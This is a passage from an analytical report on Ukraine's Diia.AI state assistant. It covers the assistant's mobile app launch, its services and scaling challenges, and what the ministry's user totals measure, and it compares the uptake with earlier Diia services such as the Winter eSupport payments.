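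The ministry has met the recommendation on outside models, at least in general terms, by naming Google and Gemini. Users can still contact Diia's support team, according to dev.ua's launch-day report, *Say 'Hello' to 'Diia.AI'*. That team is a help desk, not an appeals body. The public accounts don't show who supervises Diia.AI, what triggers an alert or how long the ministry keeps the records. The guide is advisory, so none of this puts the ministry in breach of it.

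How much a formal appeal would help depends on the error. A residence extract is a copy of a record, and the agent does not decide what the record should contain. If the address is wrong, the register needs correcting, and Ukraine's personal data law already gives people the right to demand changes to inaccurate data. According to the guide, organisations must still handle such requests when they use an AI agent.

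People have less recourse when the agent gives them wrong advice than when a document is faulty. Someone who misses a deadline because the agent gave them the wrong date has no document to correct and no official decision to challenge. They can complain to the support team, but the ministry has not explained who would be responsible for the loss.

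## The move into the mobile app in May 2026

The ministry released Diia.AI in the Diia app on 14 May 2026, eight and a half months after opening it on the portal. Borniakov announced the release at Mintsyfra Summit 2026 (Mintsyfra is the ministry's short name in Ukrainian), glavnoe.in.ua reported. When the portal version launched, Fedorov's team expected the assistant to reach the app "soon", according to LIGA.net's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal*.

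To use the agent, people updated the app, tapped the Diia.AI icon and typed a request. The icon is in the app's bottom menu, according to a post on Diia's official Telegram channel quoted by the news site ForkLog. App users were therefore much more likely to come across the agent than people who rarely visited the portal.

All app users seem to have got access at once. dev.ua reported the next day that the button appeared after users updated the app, and that the ministry was inviting everybody to try it. The launch announcements mention no waiting list, quota or regional trial. App stores can take a few days to deliver an update, so some users may have received it later.

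On 22 May, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google допомагає Мінцифрі інтегрувати штучний інтелект у державні сервіси*, citing the ministry, reported that officials were working out how many servers they would need for peak demand during a "mass launch" of Diia.AI. This sounds as if the launch was still to come, although the agent had been open to all app users for eight days and reportedly had one million users. The phrase may refer to a full release after the beta, or to a publicity campaign. It is weak evidence for a staged rollout, since the report doesn't mention anyone still waiting for access.

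### The three services at launch

Two of the three services are residence extracts, which the Ministry of Digital Transformation calls "residency certificates" in its English launch statement. Adults can order their own, and parents can order a child's in the same chat. The third service is paying traffic fines.

Ordering an extract doesn't change the registration, so the new service didn't help people who could no longer declare a place of residence through Diia.

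The ministry's main selling point was that people no longer had to look for the extract in the app's menu. The document was not new, and someone who already knew where to find it would save a few taps at most. The chat was more useful to people who didn't know which document they needed, or that Diia could issue it. It also gave them advice, as it did on the portal. The Telegram post lists round-the-clock consultations, help with choosing a service and step-by-step instructions.

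In the app, the agent could issue a residence extract but not an income certificate, which was the only document it issued on the portal. Dev.ua wrongly gave an income certificate as an example of what the new app chatbot could produce. The ministry's launch statement doesn't explain why the two channels offered different documents. Perhaps the developers started in each channel with a service that was already running there.

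In May 2026, the two versions of the agent together offered four services, counting the two extracts separately. That was still two fewer than Fedorov had promised at the portal launch.

### How a fine notice differs from a request

When a user asks for an extract, the agent has to interpret the message before Diia can fetch anything from a register. The process for a fine notice starts instead when the authorities record a fine. Diia matches the fine to a user, and the agent posts a notice in the chat with a payment link. The ministry calls this "event-driven" payment.

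Sending a notice requires much less artificial intelligence than answering a request, because there is no message to interpret. A fixed rule could send a standard text and a link whenever a new fine appears. The ministry hasn't said what Gemini contributes at this stage, if anything. The language model would matter more if the driver replied to ask what the fine was for or how long they had to pay.

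The agent and the notices are also likely to go wrong in different ways. The agent might misread a request and offer the wrong document, but the user would probably notice and ask again. A notice of a fine could reach the wrong person, for example if someone had sold a car but the register still listed them as its owner. The recipient didn't ask for anything and may not know whether the fine is theirs.

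The agent only supplies the link, so the user still has to decide whether to pay. The launch statement doesn't mention a way to dispute a fine in the chat. If there isn't one, the agent has made fines easier to pay but not to contest, which matters more when the record is wrong than when someone has clearly parked illegally.

Fraud is another possible problem. Criminals can send fake fines with payment links, and a genuine service that sends similar notices could make the fakes more believable. Notices inside Diia have some protection because they appear in an app where the user has already proved their identity, but this only helps if people learn to distrust similar messages that arrive by text or email.

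Of the three services, the fine notice comes closest to the ministry's Agentic State, but it only tells people what they owe. The new minister, Ferchuk, described a more ambitious version in August, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги*. Diia would use basic facts from state registers, such as whether a person is a student or belongs to a group entitled to benefits, to suggest programmes and payments. The ministry planned to launch the first such service by the end of 2026 and was still looking for a way to show suggestions without annoying people.

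That plan makes the ministry's claim in May that its assistant "works proactively" look premature, unless a notice about a fine is enough.

### Why the app was the harder step

Ovcharenko called the move to mobile "the biggest challenge" in his October 2025 interview, which the Ministry of Digital Transformation summarised. If 25% of mobile users turned to the agent, as in his scenario, that would be about 5.5 million people, or 6 million based on the app's user total in May 2026.

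He didn't say how many messages those people would send, but it can be roughly estimated from the portal's first two weeks, when the average user sent 3.2 messages. At that rate, 5.5 million people would send about 17.6 million. Ovcharenko expected the portal to reach 300,000 requests a month, so if a request is the same as a message, this would be nearly five years of portal traffic.

| Scenario | People | Messages per person | Total messages | Average rate |
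|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal, Ovcharenko's higher forecast | not given | – | 300,000 a month | about 7 a minute |
| A quarter of app users try the agent once, spread over a month | 5.5 million | 3.2 | 17.6 million a month | about 7 a second |
| A quarter of daily users of digital government services use it every day | 300,000 a day | 4.4 | 1.3 million a day | about 15 a second |

The last row allows for the many app users who rarely open the app. It uses Fedorov's figure of 1.2 million daily users of digital government services and the portal's launch-day average of 4.4 messages. The load is heavier than in the second row because these users, though far fewer, return every day. Both rows are only illustrations. People may well write fewer messages on a phone, and Fedorov's figure covers more than the app.

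Traffic would come in peaks. Millions of people might open the app on the same evening after a news report or a push notification, so the system has to cope with the busiest minute. The ministry later counted 3 million users in the first month, a little over half of the 5.5 million in Ovcharenko's scenario, so he was right to plan for something on that scale.

Ovcharenko named four difficulties: scaling the architecture, connecting the agent to registers, managing the load and, most importantly, security.

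The ministry can rent more capacity for Gemini, the language model behind Diia.AI, but every message also passes through Diia's own security filter and data gateway. Unless their capacity grows too, they will slow the service down however quickly Gemini answers.

The registers are a different kind of problem because other bodies run many of them. Portal users ordered about three certificates for every 100 people. If app users behaved the same way, most chats would not reach a register, and 5.5 million users would order about 165,000 documents. Notices about fines are harder to estimate because Diia has to get data on new fines even for drivers who have never written to the agent.

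Extra servers at the ministry can't help when a register is down. On 28 September 2026, documents and some services in Diia were temporarily unavailable because of technical work at the State Migration Service, according to Glavcom's *Кредитну історію тепер можна отримати через Дія.AI*. Chat requests that depended on the same source presumably failed too.

Security gets harder with scale because the filter has to check hostile messages as well as sincere ones. The day after the app release, Borniakov said the wave of people testing the bot's defences had subsided somewhat, but he was talking about the portal, and the app had just given the agent a potential audience several times larger.

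### Google, UK DIGIT and EGAP

Компьютерное Обозрение reported that Google provided cloud resources as a grant, in addition to Gemini and Vertex AI, and that the project initially ran on these resources. Eight days after the app release, the ministry was negotiating with Google for more resources and special support terms. The negotiations may have been routine planning, but the ministry had opened the agent to about 24 million people before settling how much computing power a mass launch would need.

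The ministry also wanted to rely less on outside clouds. It was testing a hybrid setup in which its own servers, fitted with AI processors, would take part of the load and external clouds the rest. Technical tests would decide the split. The OECD directory entry on the portal version already describes a hybrid of local systems and cloud, so the plan to do more of the AI processing locally was probably what was new in May.

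The report doesn't specify which model would run on those servers. One candidate is Siaivo, a national language model the ministry is developing with Kyivstar, a Ukrainian telecoms company. EconoTimes reported that, by the time of Kyivstar's third-quarter report, Siaivo had a version with 26 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Nothing published so far shows that Diia.AI has switched to it.

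Two aid programmes, UK DIGIT and EGAP, supported the app version. UK DIGIT (Digitalisation for Growth, Integrity and Transparency) provided what the ministry calls expert support. The British government's UK International Development funds the programme, and the Eurasia Foundation runs it. The East Europe Foundation runs EGAP, a Swiss-Ukrainian programme. Viktor Liakh, the East Europe Foundation's president, described the agent as one of the innovations the foundation is carrying out within EGAP with Swiss support.

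Neither the ministry's launch statement nor EGAP's *Diia.AI on smartphones* gives the cost of the work or each partner's share. EGAP's page repeats much of the ministry's text almost word for word, so it confirms that EGAP was involved but is not an independent account of how well the agent works. The ministry's statement also quotes Annette Kroeber-Riel, a Google vice president, calling the smartphone launch a "revolution", but this is not an independent assessment either.

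### Voice on the portal and new functions in the app

On 15 July 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation added a voice mode to the portal. Users press a button with a sound wave, ask a question, and get the answer aloud and as text. According to the ministry, voice mode starts only after the user confirms it in the settings, and it filters out background noise. Voice mode can do everything the portal's text chat can. ZN.UA's *Дія.АI навчилася розуміти голосові запити користувачів* also describes it as a portal function.

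In *Дія стає ближчою*, a column published the same day by the broadcaster 24 Kanal, Valeriia Koval (2026) wrote that smartphone users could press a microphone instead of typing, and could already ask the assistant in the app for several things by voice. But the ministry's announcement covers only the portal, and EconoTimes reported that in October the ministry was still aiming to bring voice to the app by the end of 2026. Koval probably confused the portal and app versions.

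Her list of functions still suggests that by July the app's text chat could check traffic fines, bring up a child's birth certificate, share a vehicle registration certificate and handle donations to Ukraine's defence forces. If she was right, drivers could ask the agent about fines instead of waiting for a notice. Most of the additions seem to involve documents and payments that people could already manage in Diia, so the gain was again that they were easier to find.

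### Credit history in September

The ministry announced a larger addition on 26 September, a credit history report that people can order from the agent. Finance.ua and Glavcom both report that this function is in the app. The user asks for their credit history, and Diia.AI sends a request with their verified tax number to the Ukrainian Bureau of Credit Histories (UBKI). The bureau searches its database, and the user receives a PDF report to save. If something goes wrong, the agent suggests going to the bureau's website.

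To get a credit report, people previously had to register with a credit bureau and wait a day for it to verify them, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Чи не брали на вас кредит*. Diia has already verified its users' identities, so it can skip both steps. The report can help someone find a loan that a fraudster took out in their name, or check for mistakes before applying for credit.

Each person can get only one free report a year, and if they have already used it, the agent tells them when the next one is due. Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's Chief AI Officer, said further reports would cost 90 hryvnias each, but that the ministry had not yet connected the paid option. In the meantime, the agent can show a free report that the bureau has already produced. An old report is little help to someone who checked in January and suspects fraud in June, because it won't include the new loan.

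If the report shows a loan the user never took out, the agent explains where to get help but doesn't file a complaint. At launch the service worked with only one bureau, UBKI, though the ministry said it was ready to add others that could make the technical connection. A clean UBKI report therefore can't rule out a loan that appears only in another bureau's records.

Diia has to send the tax number to the bureau so the bureau can find the right person. This doesn't contradict the ministry's assurance that personal data stays out of language models, since the bureau is a separate recipient. Kyslyi said Diia.AI does not store the credit data. Glavcom reported that users can also clear the chat and delete its history.

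### What had reached the app by December

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine published another update in its *News and events* on 24 October, under a title beginning "Photos in Diia chat, new Diia.AI capabilities". The title lists the photos separately from the capabilities, so the photos may belong to another chat, such as the help desk's. It also doesn't show whether the new capabilities were for the app, the portal or both.

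| Function | Date | Portal | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income certificate | 1 September 2025 | Yes | Not on the launch list |
| Adult and child residence extracts | 14 May 2026 | Not on the July list | Yes |
| Fine notices with a payment link | 14 May 2026 | Not on the July list | Yes |
| Fine checks, birth certificate, vehicle document, donations | By 15 July 2026 | Not on the July list | Yes, according to Koval |
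| Voice | 15 July 2026 | Yes | Target of end of 2026 |
| Credit history | 26 September 2026 | Not stated | Yes |
| Photos and "new capabilities" | 24 October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Voice appears not to have reached the app by early December. The ministry's AI news page, which runs to 27 November, has no announcement of it. Borniakov had mentioned the plan at DOU Day in May, with examples such as "I want to sell my car" and "register my address". To handle those requests, the agent would need to carry out a car sale or a change of address as well as understand speech, and the ministry has announced neither function.

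The same page mentions no end to the open beta, so the app version is probably still in testing. The ministry has still added functions that people may rely on for serious matters, such as finding out whether someone has borrowed money in their name.

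## How the count reached one million and what it measures

The ministry counted one million Diia.AI users in the mobile app about a week after the release on 14 May 2026, and more than 5.5 million within two months. But the ministry's Chief AI Officer said only a little over a million of those 5.5 million had held an active conversation with the agent. The million counted in May therefore probably included many people who never asked it for anything.

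### The app's running total

In an interview RBC-Ukraine published on 4 June, Valeriia Koval, a deputy minister at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, said that 100,000 people had used the agent in its first 24 hours in the app and "almost 2 million" after two weeks. Razomua.media reported the one million figure, which falls between those two, about 22 May without citing a speaker or a ministry post. The figure of 3 million for the first month comes from an EconoTimes article of 18 November, which attributes it to the ministry and seems to have taken it from a June update.

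Roman Kyslyi, the Chief AI Officer, gave the highest running total. He told the news agency Ukrinform that the agent had served more than 5.5 million users in the app, according to Voloshyn's *Понад 5 млн українців у Дія.AI* (2026), a news article of 16 July.

| Date | Cumulative app users | Who gave the figure | Average new users a day since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 100,000 | Koval | 100,000 |
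| About 22 May | 1 million | razomua.media, no speaker named | about 129,000 |
| 28 May, or up to a week later | almost 2 million | Koval | 167,000, or 77,000 if the date is 4 June |
| 14 June | 3 million | The ministry, according to EconoTimes | 59,000, or 100,000 if Koval's date is 4 June |
| 16 July | over 5.5 million | Kyslyi, according to Voloshyn | about 78,000 |

The trend depends heavily on the date of Koval's second figure. The interview came out three weeks after the launch, but both the question and her answer refer to two weeks, so the conversation probably took place about a week before publication. If so, the agent gained users faster in its second week than in its first, and then the pace fell by nearly two-thirds. If the figure dates from 4 June instead, there was no such surge or slump. The word "almost" in her figure adds to the uncertainty, because a total of 1.8 million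 on 28 May would mean about 133,000 new users a day, much the same as in the first week.

A safer comparison leaves that figure out and uses the 1 million and 3 million counts. The agent gained 2 million users in the 23 days between those counts, about 87,000 a day, and then about 78,000 a day until mid-July. New users therefore arrived fastest in the first week or two, and the pace then settled at a lower but still high level.

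Diia's ordinary traffic could produce these numbers. Dev.ua reported 1.2 million daily users of digital government services for 2025. The 100,000 people on launch day were equal to about 8% of that figure, and the later pace of 78,000 to 87,000 a day is equal to about 7%. The total would grow this fast if roughly one in every 14 or 15 visitors each day tried the agent for the first time, perhaps while using the app for something else.

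### The 3.7 million in the autumn

The period covered by the latest figure is less clear. In an RBC-Ukraine column published on 9 November about 100 days of work at the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, Ferchuk wrote that Diia.AI had helped 3.7 million citizens in three months. She took office on 16 July, so the 100 days ended on about 24 October.

The 3.7 million is presumably the number of people who used the agent during those three months, including those who had used it before. It can't be a continuation of the running total, because it is lower than the 5.5 million Kyslyi gave in July.

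If Ferchuk's "helped" means the same as Kyslyi's "served", growth slowed. The agent gained at most about 37,000 new users a day, less than half the pace of June and July. That figure assumes all 3.7 million users were new, which would put the running total above 9 million. Any returning users would lower both numbers.

Use may not have slowed. If Ferchuk counted only people who had a conversation with the agent, her figure should be compared with Kyslyi's figure of just over 1 million in two months, which would mean that use more than doubled. Her column doesn't define "helped" or specify whether the figure covers the app, the portal or both. A slowdown seems more likely to me than a doubling, since officials and journalists have tended to use "helped" loosely, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell.

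A running total would not show a slowdown like this. If everyone had stopped using the agent on 14 June, the ministry could still have reported 3 million users in December.

### The portal's users are not in the app's total

The app's count must have started from zero instead of continuing from the portal's total. More than 350,000 people had already used the agent on the portal when it reached the app, but Koval's figure for the first day in the app was 100,000.

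Later statements also give separate figures for the app and the portal. Koval gave the portal's figure of 350,000 in answer to a separate question. Kyslyi gave 5.5 million for the app and "another 400,000" for the portal, and EconoTimes noted that the two figures cover separate features.

The separation reflects how the service works. In August a member of Ferchuk's team told parliament's digital committee that the assistants in the app and on the portal had different architectures. The Ministry of Digital Transformation wanted a single assistant that would understand the context of a request in either place.

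The two totals add up to about 5.9 million users, but the number of people is lower because some will have tried both versions. Merging the chats could also make later totals hard to compare with earlier ones. If the ministry matches users across the app and the portal, the combined total could be lower than the sum of the old ones even if nobody has left. If it adds the two totals instead, it will count some people twice.

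Growth on the portal seems to have slowed after the agent launched in the app. The portal gained roughly 50,000 users between mid-May and mid-July, or about 800 a day, compared with about 1,500 a day in the months before. Both totals are rounded, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. People who might otherwise have tried the agent on the portal may have been finding it in the app.

### What a person had to do to be counted

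None of the officials who gave these totals explained what made someone a user. It could have been opening the chat, sending a message, receiving a notice of a traffic fine there, or completing a service by obtaining a document or making a payment. These definitions would produce very different totals from the same activity.

Koval used the Ukrainian verb *skorystalysia*, meaning that people "used" the agent. The verb suggests deliberate use, so it would be an odd choice for people who only received a notice, but it doesn't show whether opening the chat was enough to be counted. Kyslyi's word, as Voloshyn reports it, was "served", which could include people who received a notice without asking for one.

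According to Kyslyi's breakdown, a little over 1 million of the 5.5 million users, or about 18%, had interacted with the agent "in the format of active dialogue". Roughly 4.5 million people were counted as users without an active dialogue, so any definition of "user" has to include them.

**Completing a service** is the least likely definition. If 3 million people had each completed at least one service in the first month, that would be about 97,000 services a day. Ferchuk's column reports 32 million uses of Diia's services in 100 days, or 320,000 a day, on a platform with more than 70 services in the app and more than 200 on the portal. The agent's three launch services would have had to account for the equivalent of about 30% of that total, even though people could still order residence extracts from the app's menu. The two figures cover different periods, but the difference is too small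 to make this definition plausible.

Fine notices could explain some of the 4.5 million but surely not most of them. The agent posts these notices automatically, so a driver could appear in the chat's records without ever writing to it. But the app has 24 million users, including people who don't own a car. For notices alone to account for all 4.5 million, nearly a fifth of those users would have had to receive one within nine weeks. Notices about older unpaid fines would raise the number of recipients, if the agent sent them, but probably not that far.

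**Sending a message** could be enough to count as a user if "active dialogue" means a longer exchange. Someone who typed "I need a residence extract", received it and left might then count as a user but not as a participant in a dialogue. But more than 4 million people would have had to stop after a very short exchange, whereas the average user sent 4.4 messages on the portal's first day. People may type less on a phone, but such a large difference would be surprising.

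**Opening the chat** fits the numbers best. The agent's icon is in the app's bottom menu, so people could easily tap it out of curiosity or by mistake and then leave. Counting these people would also help explain why the agent drew roughly 23 times as many users on its first day in the app as on its first day on the portal, although the app has only about three and a half times as many users overall. Some of that difference must come from the icon's prominence and how often people open the app, but a lower threshold for being counted would add to it.

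The app's total most likely combines a large group who opened the chat, a smaller group who received a notice, and about one in five who had a real exchange with the agent. The word "served" overstates what happened for people who only looked at a screen.

If the July share also held in May, about 180,000 of the first million had an active dialogue. The real number may have been higher, because many of the first users came specifically to try the agent. In its launch statement, the Ministry of Digital Transformation asked them to "check the AI agent with different requests", and in June Koval was still encouraging people to test it or simply chat with it. But it is very unlikely that all of the first million had a dialogue, because then almost nobody new would have started one between late May and mid-July.

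Koval took the early totals as confirmation that Ukrainians were ready to interact with a new generation of technology. They show that a very large number of people were willing to look at the agent. The number of dialogues is better evidence of readiness, and a million in two months is still a lot for a beta.

The number of users may become a less useful measure as the agent does more by itself. Kyslyi described a future in which someone could instruct it to pay all their fines of up to 500 hryvnias as soon as they appear. That person might never open the chat again, so a count of people who open it would leave them out even though the agent would complete several services for them every year.

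### How reports changed the meaning of "used"

Koval said in the interview that almost 2 million people had *used* the agent, but RBC-Ukraine wrote in the summary at the top of the same article that Diia.AI had already *helped* 2 million Ukrainians. The number of users doesn't measure how many people were helped, because it would include anyone who asked a question and got a useless answer.

The EconoTimes headline, that the agent "reached" 3 million citizens, describes the figure fairly. But the article's opening sentence goes further and says those 3 million people used the agent "to generate records and pay fines". Read literally, this means all 3 million completed a service, which is the least plausible of the possible definitions. The writer probably combined the list of launch functions with the user total.

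razomua.media's article on the million contains a subtler version of the same problem. It follows the figure with a description of what had changed, in which a person types a request in the chat and receives a service. This is an accurate account of what the agent can do. Next to the number, though, it gives the impression that a million people had done it.

Voloshyn's headline gives only the total of more than 5 million, but the article also gives, further down, the much smaller number who had an active dialogue, which makes it more informative about actual use than the other reports. The headline also says AI will pay people's fines, although Kyslyi was describing a function the ministry had yet to build.

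Ferchuk's column shows that officials also use "helped" in this way, so the word may not refer to a stricter count even when the ministry uses it.

### The support consultant's million

Diia's help desk uses a separate AI support consultant, which had handled one million inquiries by early 2026. razomua.media reported this figure in the same article as Diia.AI's one million users, so the two are easy to confuse.

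| | Diia.AI's million | The support consultant's million |
|---|---|---|
| What the number counts | People | Dialogues or inquiries |
| Where people use it | The Diia app | Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger |
| Technology | Google's Gemini on Vertex AI | ChatGPT, on Microsoft Azure |
| Time taken to reach a million | About a week | Roughly half a year or a little more |
| What it can do | Give advice, issue extracts, offer a link to pay fines | Answer questions or pass them to an operator |

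The consultant started work in June 2025 as an internal tool based on ChatGPT, according to Babel's *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed*. It covered a little over 45 of the most popular services, which accounted for about 65% of support requests. At the end of July it was handling 52% of requests without staff. That share had risen to 85% by the time the consultant had conducted 500,000 dialogues, according to hi-tech.ua's *Artificial intelligence handles 85% of support requests Action*.

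UNN's *AI consultant processed 90% of requests in Diia without operator involvement* reported that by the millionth dialogue, the system covered more than 165 services and handled about 90% of inquiries without an operator. At the end of each conversation, the system asks whether it has resolved the question, and it passes unusual cases to a person. razomua.media's *Diia's AI processed over 1 million requests* quotes Fedorov giving the same total, but counted in inquiries rather than dialogues.

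In its February 2026 report, the Ministry of Digital Transformation described this million as people. But in May, razomua.media still reported almost 900,000 unique users and more than a million requests. Since the total number of unique users can't fall, the February figure was almost certainly a count of dialogues. The difference is small here because most people wrote to the help desk only once, but it would be much larger for a service that people use every week.

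The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *One correct prompt instead of hours of routine work* (2026) reports the newest share, over 95%, for "Diia's AI assistant". This almost certainly means the support consultant, because the figure continues that product's earlier series of 52%, 85% and 90%, although the name could equally refer to Diia.AI. Nobody has published a comparable share for Diia.AI.

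These percentages measure how often help desk chats ended without a human operator, not how often the answers were correct. They include chats that people closed because they believed a wrong answer.

The consultant's count of one million dialogues is in one respect more informative than Diia.AI's count of one million users. People write to a help desk because they have a question, so the consultant's count is close to the number of questions asked, while Diia.AI's includes an unknown number of people who had no question.

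### How many documents a million users might mean

Officials have not published how many residence extracts Diia.AI has issued in the app. The portal's income certificates can roughly illustrate what that number might be.

On the portal, the agent issued 9.7 certificates for every 100 users on launch day and about 2.9 over the first month, based on figures from dev.ua. By July, it had 400,000 users and had issued more than 8,000 certificates, or about 2 per 100 users, based on figures from Kyslyi.

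| Portal rate | Documents per 100 users | Documents for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Launch day, 1 September 2025 | 9.7 | about 97,000 |
| First month | 2.9 | about 29,000 |
| Whole period to July 2026 | 2.0 | about 20,000 |
| New users from March to July 2026 | about 1 | about 10,000 |

The last row compares the July totals with March's, which were more than 200,000 users and 6,000 certificates. The next 200,000 users brought only about 2,000 more certificates. Because the totals are rounded, the rate for that period could be from about 0.5 to 1.5 certificates per 100 users, but it was clearly lower than in the first month.

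(The 8,000 also all but rules out the 350,000 certificates that dev.ua attributed to Borniakov in May. The total was still a small fraction of that two months later.)

All four rows may be too high for the app. Portal users had to find the agent and log in before typing a request, and they sent several messages on average, so they most resemble the app users who had an active dialogue. If about 180,000 of the first million app users had one, the launch-day rate would give about 17,500 documents and the first-month rate about 5,200.

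There are also reasons to expect more documents from the app. Its users are already logged in, so they skip a step where some people give up. The launch offered two kinds of extract instead of one certificate, and a parent with three children might order three documents at once. A family that needs proof of address for a school has a practical reason to finish the request, whereas many of the portal's first users were just trying out the agent.

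But the chat offers little to people who know the app's menu. Most people need a document only occasionally, while the icon appears every time they open the app.

Fines are different because paying one doesn't produce a document and the agent sends the user the notice. A driver who receives a notice with a payment link has a good reason to act on it, so the share of recipients who pay could be far above 10%. The portal has no precedent for this. It is also unclear whether the ministry would attribute a payment to the agent if the driver saw the notice in the chat but paid through a bank.

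People might use the functions in Koval's July column, such as sharing a vehicle document or donating to the defence forces, much more often than they order an extract. Each use would add to the number of completed actions, but a donation is not a public service in the usual sense, and sharing a document differs from issuing one. A total of "services provided" would therefore be hard to interpret without a clear definition of what it counts.

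The illustration therefore gives a range of roughly 5,000 to 97,000 documents for the first million users, and I expect the true number to be in the lower half. Even 97,000 would be less than one document for every ten users.

### The figures that would show real use

A few other figures would reveal far more than the running total, and the ministry has published hardly any of them for the app.

| Figure | What it would show | Published for the portal | Published for the app |
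|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | Whether people still use the agent after the launch publicity | No | No, though Ferchuk gave 3.7 million for three months |
| Returning users | Whether people who try it find it worth using again | No | No |
| People in active dialogue | How many users actually talk to it | Not separately | Just over 1 million by mid-July |
| Completed services | How many documents and payments it delivers | Over 8,000 income certificates by mid-July | No |
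| Share of all extracts issued through the chat | Whether people prefer it to the menu | Income certificates on launch day only | No |

Ferchuk's 3.7 million comes closest to a count of active users. The running total for the same date would make it possible to calculate how many of them were returning users. For example, if the total had reached 8 million by late October, the agent would have gained 2.5 million new users since mid-July, and the other 1.2 million of the 3.7 million would have been returning users. This assumes that both figures count users in the same way and cover the same channels.

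A given number of users is also easier to reach over three months than over one. Someone who opened the chat once in August counts the same as someone who used it every day.

To measure returning users, the ministry could adapt its test for the Diia app, which counts new users who log in at least five times in 60 days. Five visits would be a lot to expect for an agent that issues residence extracts, but counting the users who return even once within 60 days would be informative. The 60 days had passed for everyone in the first million by about 21 July, so the data should have existed since then.

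A count of completed services would need separate totals for extracts, fine payments and credit reports. With only a combined total, readers couldn't tell whether users had mostly made easy payments or mostly obtained documents.

The share of extracts issued through the chat is probably the best test of the ministry's main selling point, that people no longer need to search the menu. If Diia issued 100,000 residence extracts in a month and 3,000 of them came through the agent, people would still be getting nearly all of them through the menu, however many had opened the chat. If 40,000 came through the agent, it would have changed how people use the service.

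The ministry keeps statistics on its most popular services and released some of them in 2026, razomua.media reported. It would only have to break down the number for residence extracts by route. Fedorov published that kind of breakdown for income certificates the day after the agent opened on the portal.

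## How the uptake compares with earlier Diia services

At least three earlier launches reached a million sooner than Diia.AI, two of them in less than a day. When razomua.media reported the agent's first million app users, it wrongly added that Diia.AI had got there "faster than any previous digital service from the Ministry of Digital Transformation". The article doesn't attribute the claim to an official or give figures for any earlier launch.

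### The winter payments

The clearest counterexample is Winter eSupport, a payment of 1,000 hryvnias (about $24) that the government offered in December 2024 to everyone in Ukraine outside the occupied territories, including children. The Diia app began taking applications at midnight on 1 December. Within hours, a deputy economy minister reported more than 400,000 applications, according to Ukrinform's *More than 400,000 Ukrainians have already applied for Winter eSupport*. By the afternoon there were 1.1 million applications, nearly 300,000 of them for children, according to the President of Ukraine's *Today, Ukraine Has Taken an Important Step to Support Our People* (2024). Zelenskyy later raised the first-day count to more than 2.1 million, according to Ukrinform's *President*. Fedorov's final figure for the day was over 2.5 million, according to NV's *2.5 million+ Ukrainians access governmental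 financial aid program in one day* (2024).

Parents could apply for their children as well as for themselves, so there were fewer applicants than applications. Excluding the 551,000 applications for children, about 1.95 million adults applied in one day. Excluding children's applications from the afternoon count leaves only about 800,000 adults, so the millionth person probably applied later that afternoon or in the evening.

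All of these applications must have come through Diia, because the other channels opened later. Payments through the post office began on 4 December and applications at bank branches on 10 December, according to UNN's *"Winter support": more than 2.5 million applications were submitted* (2024). To apply in Diia, people had to update the app, find the service, read the terms, choose a recipient and a bank card, and confirm their details. That is more work than opening a chat, yet the payment reached a million about a week faster.

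The government offered the payment again on 15 November 2025. Half a million applications arrived in the first two hours (President of Ukraine, *Today, Our Winter Support Program Has Been Launched*, 2025), five times the number of people who used Diia.AI in its first 24 hours in the app. Applications passed one million the same day, including 106,000 for children (Interfax-Ukraine, *Zelenskyy*). They reached 2.5 million after one day (dev.ua, *In one day, 2.5 million Ukrainians submitted applications for UAH 1,000*) and 5 million after two (dev.ua, *5 million Ukrainians have already applied for the winter thousand*).

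Fedorov called the 2.5 million applications in December 2024 "an absolute record for digital services". He also called the payment the most widely used online service in the world, which can't have been true. By the ministry's own account, then, the record was a million applications in less than a day, whereas Diia.AI took about eight days to reach a million users.

The payment can be counted as a Diia service, even if it was the Ministry of Economy's programme, because the application was a service in the Diia app and Zelenskyy thanked both ministries for the technical work. The claim fails even without the government payments, because the Diia app itself reached a million users sooner.

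### The Diia app and the first eSupport

One million people used the Diia app in its first three days in February 2020, and it had 2.3 million users by 22 April, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukrainians should be able to get all services from the state online* (2020). The app started with no users and offered only a digital driving licence and a vehicle registration certificate. People had to install it and prove their identity to get either.

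SecureIDNews' *New Ukraine Diia digital ID is a hit with citizens* (2020) cites the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, for a much lower early figure of 360,000 digital driving licences in the first week. Both figures can be right if the million includes everyone who opened the app, because many of those people had no driving licence and others may have failed to get theirs to appear. In that case, at most about a third of the early users had obtained a digital licence.

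The original eSupport programme probably also reached one million people faster than Diia.AI. It opened in the app on 19 December 2021 and paid 1,000 hryvnias to people vaccinated against COVID-19, to spend on things such as books, cinema tickets and train travel. Officials don't seem to have published a first-day count, but more than 5.5 million people had applied by 28 December, according to the President of Ukraine's *Some 5.5 million Ukrainians take advantage of offer to receive payments* (2021). That averages about 610,000 applications a day, a rate that would put the millionth on the second day.

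The true date could be somewhat later, because some people may have waited until the 29 December deadline for the first round of payments. Even so, Diia.AI was not faster. That would have required more than 4.5 million people to apply on the last day of the count, but Ukrainian News Agency's *2.3 Million Ukrainians Already Received Payment Of UAH 1,000* (2021) reports 4.5 million applications at an earlier briefing.

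PrivatBank (2021) reported reaching a million even faster, with customers opening more than a million eSupport cards in the first day. However, these were bank cards, and customers could open them from 15 December, four days before Diia took its first public applications, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2021). The cards don't count towards the ministry's own uptake, but they show that many people were ready to apply when the service opened.

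A cash payment does not guarantee this kind of rush. In December 2020 the government offered 8,000 hryvnias, eight times the winter payment, in connection with tighter quarantine rules. By 18 December it had received just over 200,000 applications through the Diia portal and app, according to the President of Ukraine's *Head of State* (2020). The app was much smaller then, and far fewer people qualified than for the winter payments, which had a simple form and were open to almost everyone.

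### COVID certificates and National Cashback

Diia.AI reached a million users faster than two other well-known launches. Diia's COVID-19 certificates were in final beta testing when the European Union recognised them in August 2021, according to the Ministry of Health of Ukraine's *Ukrainian COVID certificates in "Diia" are officially recognized by the EU*. By 24 September, "almost a million" people had generated an international certificate in the app, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainians can generate international COVID-19 vaccination certificate on Diia portal*. Reaching a million therefore took at least four weeks, and probably about five.

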